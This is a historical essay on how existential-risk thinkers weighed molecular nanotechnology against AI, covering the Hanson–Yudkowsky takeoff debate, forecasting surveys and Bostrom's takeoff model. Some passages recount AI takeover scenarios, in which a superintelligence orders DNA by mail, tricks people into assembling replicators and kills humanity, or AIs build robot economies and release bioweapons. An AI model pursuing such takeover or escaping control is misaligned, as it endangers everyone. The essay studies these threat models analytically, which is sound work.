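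*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men. Drexler answered that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines in living cells that do precise chemistry without fingers.

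Smalley responded to the comparison by pointing out that enzymes work in water, which rules out making many useful materials, including steel and silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines worked like enzymes, they would have the same limits, and if they worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had missed for centuries. Drexler replied that the machines wouldn't need a liquid because conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together. He argued that controlling where molecules meet would also prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

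Drexler and Smalley's real disagreement was about the length of that list, which only experiments could settle. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on his experience as a chemist. Both also had a stake in public opinion. Smalley was a leading supporter of the American government's nanotechnology programme and feared that talk of disaster would cost it public support. Drexler wanted a large engineering effort, and told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

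Drexler's allies thought he had won. Phoenix's group concluded that Smalley had failed to show why the technology couldn't work, and the Foresight Institute (2003) published that conclusion. This is fair, but Drexler hadn't shown that it could work either. Someone worried about extinction has good reason to keep worrying if the technology hasn't been proved impossible, but a funding agency usually wants stronger evidence before it funds something.

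Congress had asked for an independent assessment of a related method, self-assembly, in which molecules form a structure by themselves, as water does when it freezes. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a National Research Council committee judged the method feasible for making materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so complicated products almost always come out faulty. For example, if one join in a million goes wrong, an object with a million joins has a 37% chance of being perfect, and one with ten million has a chance of about 0.005%. Drexler's factories were supposed to avoid this by controlling each step, and the committee chose to consider them as well.

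The committee found some encouraging experiments. In 2004 scientists connected with an Australian quantum computing project had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. But the committee saw a "vast gulf" between such slow, difficult work and manufacturing in a factory. It calculated that if chipmakers kept halving the size of their smallest features every five years or so, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046, much later than Yudkowsky's date of 2010. This wasn't a forecast for assemblers, and the committee warned that nobody could predict the actual course of development.

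According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found it very difficult to predict how reliable molecular factories would be. It saw no experiments that could support a prediction and recommended doing some. It called the existing theoretical studies "visionary engineering analysis". The Institute correctly presented the recommendation as a call for research, but few funders followed it up.

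The government was already spending heavily on other work called "nanotechnology". By 2003 the word covered so many kinds of work that Drexler had started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing". The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that politicians in Washington believed they were investing in his vision, but most of the money went to new materials, chemistry and electronics. Smalley's doubts probably mattered more to the people who decided on grants than to the Extropians, who mostly knew Drexler's side of the argument. Even if Smalley didn't persuade the community, the lack of money for molecular manufacturing could still affect its views, because it left little progress to fear.

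### The 2008 Oxford survey

Neither line of criticism had removed nanotechnology from the list by July 2008, when FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
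|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
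| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Participants gave nanotechnology weapons and AI the same median probability of causing extinction, but thought nanotechnology weapons two and a half times as likely as AI to kill a million people. For AI, the median for extinction was half the median for a million deaths and the same as the median for a billion. For nanotechnology weapons, the median for extinction was only a fifth of the median for a million deaths. Medians from a group don't have to fit together like one person's probabilities, but these suggest that participants imagined AI killing either few people or everyone, and pictured a nanotechnology disaster as something more like a terrible war.

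The estimated risk of extinction from nanotechnology accidents was a tenth of that from nanotechnology weapons. Fear of grey goo had therefore already faded by 2008, while fear of war using nanotechnology hadn't. We would expect this if people had accepted the arguments of Freitas and of Phoenix and Drexler, though Bostrom had ranked deliberate misuse above accidents in 2002, before Phoenix and Drexler's paper.

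The numbers are rough. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal, told readers to treat it with caution, and did not report how many people answered. Everyone who did had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, which may have skewed the results. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the true medians are lower. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because the median estimate was 5% for extinction by nanotechnology weapons but 4% for extinction by all wars, although those weapons would most obviously be used in a war. Perhaps some participants were thinking of terrorists, or considered only familiar weapons when they estimated the risk from war.

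Some participants wanted governments not to fund emerging technologies such as nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would get them first. In *The Future of Humanity*, a book chapter published the following year, Bostrom still put nanotechnology beside biotechnology and superintelligence among the most severe risks of the century. He thought nanotechnology might lead to weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or biological weapons.

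### When the dates passed

In April 2005 Mike Treder, the director of Phoenix's group, wrote in a column for the IEET, a futurist think tank, that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely "within the next ten years". In 1995 Drexler had also predicted it for 2015. Yudkowsky had expected it by 2010. All these dates passed without an assembler, which gave people who had believed them good reason to trust the next such forecast less.

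But the same column opened with another failed prediction. Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko had encouraged Yudkowsky in 1999, expected to see the Singularity in less than ten years. The Singularity Institute had also guessed wrongly that its AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010. Missed dates alone therefore don't explain why fear of nanotechnology faded, since they would have ended fear of AI at about the same time.

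The timing doesn't fit either, at least for Yudkowsky, the most influential writer. He came to see AI as the main threat between 2000 and 2004, when his predicted dates for nanotechnology were still in the future. The missed dates better explain why the fear didn't come back. From 2012, deep learning gave people who worried about AI a steady supply of new results to cite. Someone who worried about assemblers in 2015 had little more to show than Drexler had in 1992, when he published his main technical book.

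### A danger that would come with AI

A person can also stop worrying about nanotechnology without deciding that it is impossible or safe. It is a separate danger only if it arrives before superintelligence does, so the risk it adds is

chance that nanotechnology comes first × chance of disaster if it does

Someone might think there is a 90% chance that nanotechnology will arrive before superintelligence, and a 50% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does, which makes the risk 45%. If she later lowers the first number to 10%, the risk falls to 5%, even though she thinks assemblers are as dangerous as before. Any danger that remains once a superintelligence exists depends on what that superintelligence does.

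In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence might get from an internet connection to nanotechnology. It would work out how to design proteins, email the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pay somebody to mix the results or trick them into doing it. The proteins would form a crude molecular machine that could build better ones.

The connection with AI explains his change better than the other three reasons. By 2000 he already thought nanowar was much more likely than grey goo, he didn't accept the chemists' objections, and he changed his mind before the dates passed. The connection explains other people's changes less well. Bostrom agreed in 2002 that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology, but he kept treating them as separate risks for years.

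Fear of nanotechnology also faded partly because many of LessWrong's readers were newcomers who had learned about existential risk from Yudkowsky's essays and had never belonged to Drexler's circle. The site's early surveys included a question about which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2012 and 2013, when over a thousand people took part each year, more respondents chose an engineered pandemic than chose AI, and only a few per cent chose nanotechnology. The median respondent expected the Singularity late in the century.

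These answers can't be compared with the Oxford medians, because each person could choose only one disaster. Somebody who gave engineered pandemics 6% and nanotechnology 5% would count only towards pandemics. The answers do show that both AI and biology had replaced nanotechnology as what people feared most. Fear of biology was also easier to justify, because the dangerous organisms already existed.

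### Funders and rankings

In 2015 Open Philanthropy reviewed the risks of atomically precise manufacturing, another name for what Drexler proposed. It found little agreement about whether the technology was feasible or when anyone might develop it. Drexler told the organisation that a factory of this kind posed no risk of a large-scale accident, and that dangerous products would have to be made on purpose. The people it consulted also thought a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government was running a secret programme.

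If little is happening and there will be warning when that changes, it is sensible to wait, because money spent now does less good than money spent later. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area the next year and never did the same for nanotechnology. It could make that choice without concluding that assemblers were harmless.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, published the best-known ranking of existential risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI that isn't aligned with human values and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He gave nanotechnology no separate figure. He discussed it briefly, considered misuse the greater concern, and grouped it with other human-made risks, which together got 1 in 50. In 2008, participants at a conference held by FHI had rated nanotechnology as great a risk as AI. Ord's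 figures are one person's judgement and the conference's are medians, but that difference can't explain such a large change.

### Nanotechnology as an AI's weapon

Nanotechnology came back to prominence in June 2022 with Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*. He repeated the scheme with mail-order DNA and added that the machines would build "diamondoid bacteria". These would copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. They closely resemble the airborne replicators in Freitas's paper, which Yudkowsky had commented on before its publication. Freitas had tried to show that defenders could cope with such machines. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody is looking for them, and their designer is far more intelligent than the defenders.

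Chemists and physicists objected that the scheme skips the hard part, which is getting from one kind of chemistry to another. Proteins work in water, while Drexler's diamond structures would need dry, tightly controlled conditions. Smalley had raised the same question, and Drexler answered in 2003 that the work could go in stages, using self-assembled machines in liquid to gain a little control over reactions and then using that control to build better machines. He expected this to take a long, coordinated engineering effort. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI does it in secret and without years of trial and error.

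In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the research on building diamond this way and found that even the simplest steps had hardly got beyond computer simulations. By then, DeepMind's AlphaFold had removed part of one obstacle by making it much easier to predict the shapes of natural proteins, but designing a working factory requires much more than predicting shapes. Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but nobody knows whether it can eliminate almost all of them.

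Yudkowsky replies that his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular method. He offered it as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would find a method at least as effective, and that the more intelligent it was, the harder its method would be for people to guess. This is reasonable as far as killing people is concerned, since an engineered disease might be enough and requires no new kind of chemistry.

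In these scenarios, nanotechnology also keeps the AI running after everyone is dead, which a disease couldn't do. An AI that kills everyone loses the people who run its power stations and make its chips. With assemblers, it could do without them almost immediately. Otherwise it would need robots, factories and mines, which would take longer to build and be much harder to hide. People who reject the nanotechnology can still think that AI will probably kill everyone, but they have less reason to expect it to happen without warning.

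*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows this slower route. In its worse ending, AIs build a robot economy with human cooperation, then kill people with biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Neither its 2025 nor its 2026 edition treats molecular nanotechnology as a separate risk category.

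## Longer timelines and the dispute over a sudden takeoff (2006–2014)

In 2000 the Singularity Institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010. By then, its leaders had mostly stopped naming a year. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people would like to know but probably can't. In an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, he imagined an AGI project "30 years from now" that was about to destroy the world. This was a passing remark, not a forecast, but the date was far later than his 1999 goal of finishing by 2010.

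In August 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the institute since late 2011, said on Reddit that his probability distribution for the first superhuman AI was wide and peaked around 2060. In a chapter from the same year, he and Anna Salamon argued that nobody should be 90% sure that AI would arrive within the century, or 90% sure that it wouldn't. Bostrom had made a case in 1998 for superintelligence by 2033, but in 2008 he put the chance of that at less than half.

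AI researchers in general were even more doubtful. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports unpublished results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the meeting there that founded the field. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought it would take more than fifty years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought machines never would.

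Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, was the main exception. He had recently finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. A blog post by Al Fin (2009), *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reports that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. In December 2011 Legg left this forecast unchanged and said that 2025 was the most likely year and 2028 the mean. He may have been less confident that it would arrive by 2036 than this range suggests. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, while the earlier range implies about a 95% chance by 2036.

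Legg's reasons included the familiar one about hardware. He expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but no machine reached that speed on the standard benchmark until 2022. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language by about the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and control a robot arm, came close in 2022. Both predictions were a few years early, but Legg has hardly moved his main date. He now applies that date to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

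Legg also considered AI the greatest risk of the century. In a 2011 interview, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a year of reaching human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

### One project or many firms

When AI will reach human level is a separate question from how long people will then have to respond. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the second question at length in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

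Yudkowsky pictured what he later called, borrowing someone else's phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team would combine a few deep insights with published research to build a program intelligent enough to rewrite itself. The program would soon become more capable than everyone else put together. Hanson expected many firms to improve AI gradually while buying from and copying one another, so that nobody would get very far ahead.

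Hanson expected the change to be fast. By his estimates, the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 250 the first time and 60 the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But he doubted that one project could keep most of this growth for itself.

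Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted their money. It would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and eventually emerge able to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming radically more productive. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

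Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did not change the inventors' brains. He saw the same limit throughout history. Natural selection produced cats and people but rarely changed how natural selection itself works, the invention of sex being one exception. People produced science and writing but still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. He argued that an AI that could rewrite all of its own code would be the first thing on Earth to improve the whole process by which it improves. He told Hanson, "You are drawing the wrong graph", because he thought such a machine made it a mistake to extrapolate from past economic growth.

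Hanson tested this idea. If changes to the process that produces improvements matter most, growth should have jumped most with natural selection and human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Perhaps two of these matched the five dramatic events he listed from the fossil record. The jumps with the first humans, farming and industry were all of similar size. Writing did appear at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

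Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been thinking of farming, and that it hadn't occurred to him to derive predictions like these. He also questioned what Hanson was measuring. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy to hunt 20% better, evolution has produced a better hunter, but a fixed supply of rabbits will support fewer wolves. Hanson's best question in the exchange was why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed things up if past ones hadn't. Yudkowsky could protect his theory by denying that it made predictions about growth, but then he couldn't use the history of growth to support it.

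Hanson's evidence also had a weakness, since he was extrapolating from only a few transitions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested his pattern by imagining small changes to history. A different climate or geography could have changed when farming began. Industry might have begun with the ancient Greeks, or much later if Europe had had little coal. If the dates and speeds depended on such accidents, they are of little use for predicting the next transition.

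### Knowledge, design and uploads

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind intelligent, and they drew opposite lessons from the work of Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky had admired Lenat's self-modifying program Eurisko. Lenat concluded from it that a program stops making progress unless it already knows a great deal, so he started CYC, a database of hand-typed facts. Hanson agreed with Lenat, and thought AI researchers paid too much attention to a mind's architecture, or design, and too little to its content. If content matters most, a team in a basement can't produce enough of it alone, while firms can buy it from each other.

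Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure, yet no amount of teaching makes a chimpanzee a scientist. He also expected AIs with different designs to have trouble using each other's knowledge. Hanson could reply that humans owe most of their power to what they have learned from other people over thousands of years. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a mind needs a good enough design before it can use such knowledge, but it does not show that further improvements to the design would bring equally large gains.

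Hanson still thought that uploads would probably arrive before anybody designed a mind from scratch. Uploads require fast computers, detailed brain scans and good models of brain cells. He expected a fairly gradual change if computers were the last to be ready, because many teams would see it coming and the first uploads would be expensive. But his scenario allowed for a sudden change if the cell models came last, because computers would already be cheap and whoever had the first working model could make many copies at once. Carl Shulman argued in a guest post that uploads could also cause a hard takeoff.

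Each man conceded some points. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead, such as how much rivals can learn from each other and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices. He called his own comparisons with evolution "at best good for qualitative predictions". He also agreed that if the next big innovation were merely a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, the economy might double every seven years, because the basic pattern of growth would not change. Hanson accepted that, all else being equal, improvements to the process of improvement are probably stronger than other improvements. He also agreed that some winners had taken everything, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth.

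Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in June 2011, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience voted on whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate it favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson wrote that the shift probably reflected little on him, because contrarians usually win such debates. He now thought the disagreement was about whether researchers still had a few very powerful insights about thinking to discover, or a great many small ones. Neither man could show which was true in 2011, and deep learning later provided new evidence for them to argue over.

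### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to state the question more precisely. He asked how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and whether those gains continue as it repeats the process. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) thought the paper well worth reading after the debate because it was more rigorous and systematic.

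He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows when *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out when *k* is below 1. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same value of *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. With a slightly higher *k*, Fermi might have been unable to stop the reaction, and it might have killed him.

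A simple model shows how something similar could happen with AI. Let *C* be an AI's capability, and suppose it grows at the rate

*r* × *C*^*p*

The exponent *p* describes the returns on reinvestment. When *p* is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. It improves less than twice as fast when *p* is below 1, because the next improvements are harder to find, and more than twice as fast when *p* is above 1. The table shows how long growth takes if *C* starts at 1 and *r* is 0.1 a year, so capability initially grows by 10% a year in every case.

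| Capability reached | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 | 43 years | 23 years | 13.7 years |
| 100 | 180 years | 46 years | 18.0 years |
| 1,000 | 612 years | 69 years | 19.4 years |

With *p* at 1.5, the last step from 100 to 1,000 takes about 16 months, and the formula gives infinite capability after 20 years, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth first. The early years are just as important for the debate. After five years the three capabilities are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, which would be very hard to tell apart with any real measure of intelligence, so people could watch AI improve for years without learning which column described it.

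Yudkowsky had described a case with *p* equal to 2 in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In this case, chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. This assumes that each doubling needs no more work than the one before, and that the AIs never have to wait for a factory.

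The 2013 paper sets out three possibilities:

- **A fizzle.** Each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so a mind that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). If *w* is a million, the return is about 13.8, and reinvesting that return adds roughly 0.00001 more. AIs as clever as John von Neumann turn out not to be worth building.
- **Combustion.** AI adds to a world economy that already grows exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually enough for people to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed that it was a fair description.
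- **An explosion.** An AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals far more computing power, before it needs any new factories. By the time those easy gains run out, it is intelligent enough to find harder ones.

To argue for an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky again relied on evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in intelligence apparently didn't need exponentially more selection than the last. He admitted that this was very oversimplified. He also discussed a selection effect, since only a species whose evolution went well can look back and remark how easy it was. An AI that redesigns itself might also have to understand what it is changing, which evolution didn't have to do.

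He also pointed out where his comparison with the nuclear pile failed. Uranium doesn't try to push out a control rod, but a mind that meets an obstacle will look for a way round it. That makes a fizzle less likely but doesn't rule one out, because sometimes there is no way round. The paper poses an open problem and doesn't give a value for anything like *p*.

### What past forecasts were worth

People had been predicting AI since the 1950s, so researchers could also judge the dates by the record of past predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions that two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

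The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Whenever they were writing, forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions the paper attributed to experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The paper concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that readers should be far less certain about any date for AI.

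They also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found it was wrong. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 were within five years of it.

The finding about experts was wrong too. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Sotala (2016) wrote that he was embarrassed, but that Grace had caught the error only because they had published their data. The Machine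 Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) added a warning to the paper in 2017, after the 2014 follow-up had repeated the claim.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly, with these results:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
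| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build AGI were therefore the most likely to expect it within a generation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reaches a similar conclusion from the 65 predictions left after removing duplicates and other doubtful entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for AI was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, although these groups contained only 13 and 16 people. The groups could differ because AGI researchers know more about the subject, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

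Forecasts still clustered 15 to 25 years ahead after the correction, except among the "others", but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of these forecasters had read the same arguments. People are also more likely to announce a forecast if it is exciting. AI Impacts estimated that dates in public statements were about a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. The record is good reason to put little trust in confident dates, but no reason to prefer late dates to early ones.

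### Asking the experts

Earlier surveys had mostly used small samples of particular groups, so Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that no disaster would interrupt science and to say when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They sent the survey to 549 people, and 170 (31%) answered.

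| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

For the whole sample, the median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The 2040 date is early largely because people at the AGI conferences made up 42% of those who answered. Every other group gave a date between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never", which was 4% of respondents for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. Including them would have pushed the 90% date later. Even so, these experts expected AI sooner than LessWrong readers, whose median date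 for the Singularity was late in the century.

Respondents didn't expect a hard takeoff. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within thirty years. The most cited authors gave 5% and 50%. None of them chose whole brain emulation, Hanson's preferred route, as an approach likely to contribute most, while 46% of the AGI group did.

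On average, respondents put the chance that the long-run result would be bad for humanity at 31%, with 13% for "on balance bad" and 18% for an existential catastrophe. This is often quoted as a one-in-three risk, although most of the respondents who gave high figures had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who spoke at one of those conferences, refused to answer such a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the sceptics had stayed away. Still, even the most cited authors put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average.

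### Karnofsky and "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the argument about AI risk seriously but didn't think people should give money to the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, he complained that the institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and little contact with anyone who could tell it when it was wrong.

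Karnofsky also objected to the institute's ideas. He thought that a very powerful AI designed to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had a proof of its safety, because the proof might contain a mistake. He preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car. A much more powerful program could likewise calculate which action would best achieve a goal and explain the result to a person, who would decide what to do. Karnofsky expected people to build such tools before they built machines that act on their own, and thought the institute had neglected this possibility. He considered the institute's preferred scenario very unlikely because it needed many separate things to go as the institute imagined.

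Yudkowsky replied in June that tool AI was one proposal among many, and that few other people who had thought about the problem considered it the obvious answer. He argued that while a driver can check a route at a glance, a plan to cure cancer might have a million steps, and a person would have to trust the program to point out the ones that mattered. To do that, the program would need to know what people care about, which is the problem Friendly AI was meant to solve. This shows that a tool isn't automatically safe. But people can still ignore bad advice from a machine that only gives advice, and Yudkowsky didn't show that this advantage was small.

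Muehlhauser answered the complaints about the organisation in July and accepted many of them. He said the institute had since improved its management and begun to publish more of its research. Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI and helped lead Open Philanthropy when it made AI safety a focus area.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the survey's forecasts were too confident. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100. He wrote that nobody could predict the date with any precision, and that human-level AI was only somewhat likely to arrive within the century. His argument about the danger did not depend on it arriving soon.

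He was bolder about what would happen afterwards. He defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. The speed depends on a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

Bostrom called the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". He thought effort was likely to rise sharply once an AI did most of the work on its own improvement, and that difficulty might fall at the same time. If researchers were missing one crucial idea, for example, cheap computers might already be plentiful when they found it. He also answered Hanson's point about content, arguing that an AI able to read could quickly absorb everything people had put in libraries and on the internet. He concluded that a takeoff, whenever it came, would probably be explosive.

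Dividing the problem into effort and difficulty doesn't by itself show that a takeoff would be sudden, since that depends on whether difficulty rises faster than effort. Bostrom gave plausible reasons why it might not, but he had no measurements, and neither did Yudkowsky or Hanson.

He then compared the length of a takeoff with the lead one project usually has over the next. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and in the other technological races he looked at, the gap was typically between a few months and a few years. Such a lead would be decisive in a week-long takeoff, because the first project would finish before its rivals had started. If the takeoff lasted thirty years, rivals would have time to copy the leader, buy its products or persuade a government to step in.

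## First responses to deep learning (2012–2019)

Until 2014, most arguments about takeoff concerned a machine that nobody knew how to build. Participants usually pictured a program that its designers would write by hand and understand. Starting in 2012, neural networks did things that no hand-written program could, and the community had to decide how much of its earlier view to keep.

### What early writers thought of neural networks

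Bostrom had doubted in 1998 that backpropagation would work for large networks. Yudkowsky had a more basic objection, as he generally thought researchers had to understand intelligence before creating a mind. His *Creating Friendly AI* had described the field's goal as both understanding intelligence and creating a mind at least equal to a human one.

Yudkowsky defended this in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a 2008 essay reprinted in the book of his debate with Hanson. In it, he recalls a man who asked him whether he was using neural networks. Yudkowsky replied, "I think emphatically not." The man liked neural networks because they solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky thought this was a defect, since people who don't know how their AI works can't predict that it will do anything good.

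Yudkowsky's essay lists five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding it. One was to buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. Yudkowsky accepted that copying a brain or repeating evolution would work eventually, although repeating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say the same about neural networks. He compared AI researchers who lacked insight to alchemists looking for the Philosopher's Stone.

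His defenders later pointed out that he never said neural networks couldn't lead to AGI. He had also praised backpropagation for working well on many practical problems. But the essay clearly discourages readers from expecting much of a method nobody understands. That advice was a poor guide to the next decade, though his warning about safety has held up much better.

Hanson's prediction was no better. In the same exchange he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence.

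In December 2012, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* brought Yudkowsky's essay back for discussion on LessWrong. The only commenter disagreed with the essay, arguing that machine learning already produced algorithms that nobody understood and yet outperformed the alternatives.

### Why a trained network is different

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers choose the layout, the training examples and a measure of error, and the computer finds the weights. It works out how the error would change if a weight rose slightly, then moves that weight in the direction that reduces the error:

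new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

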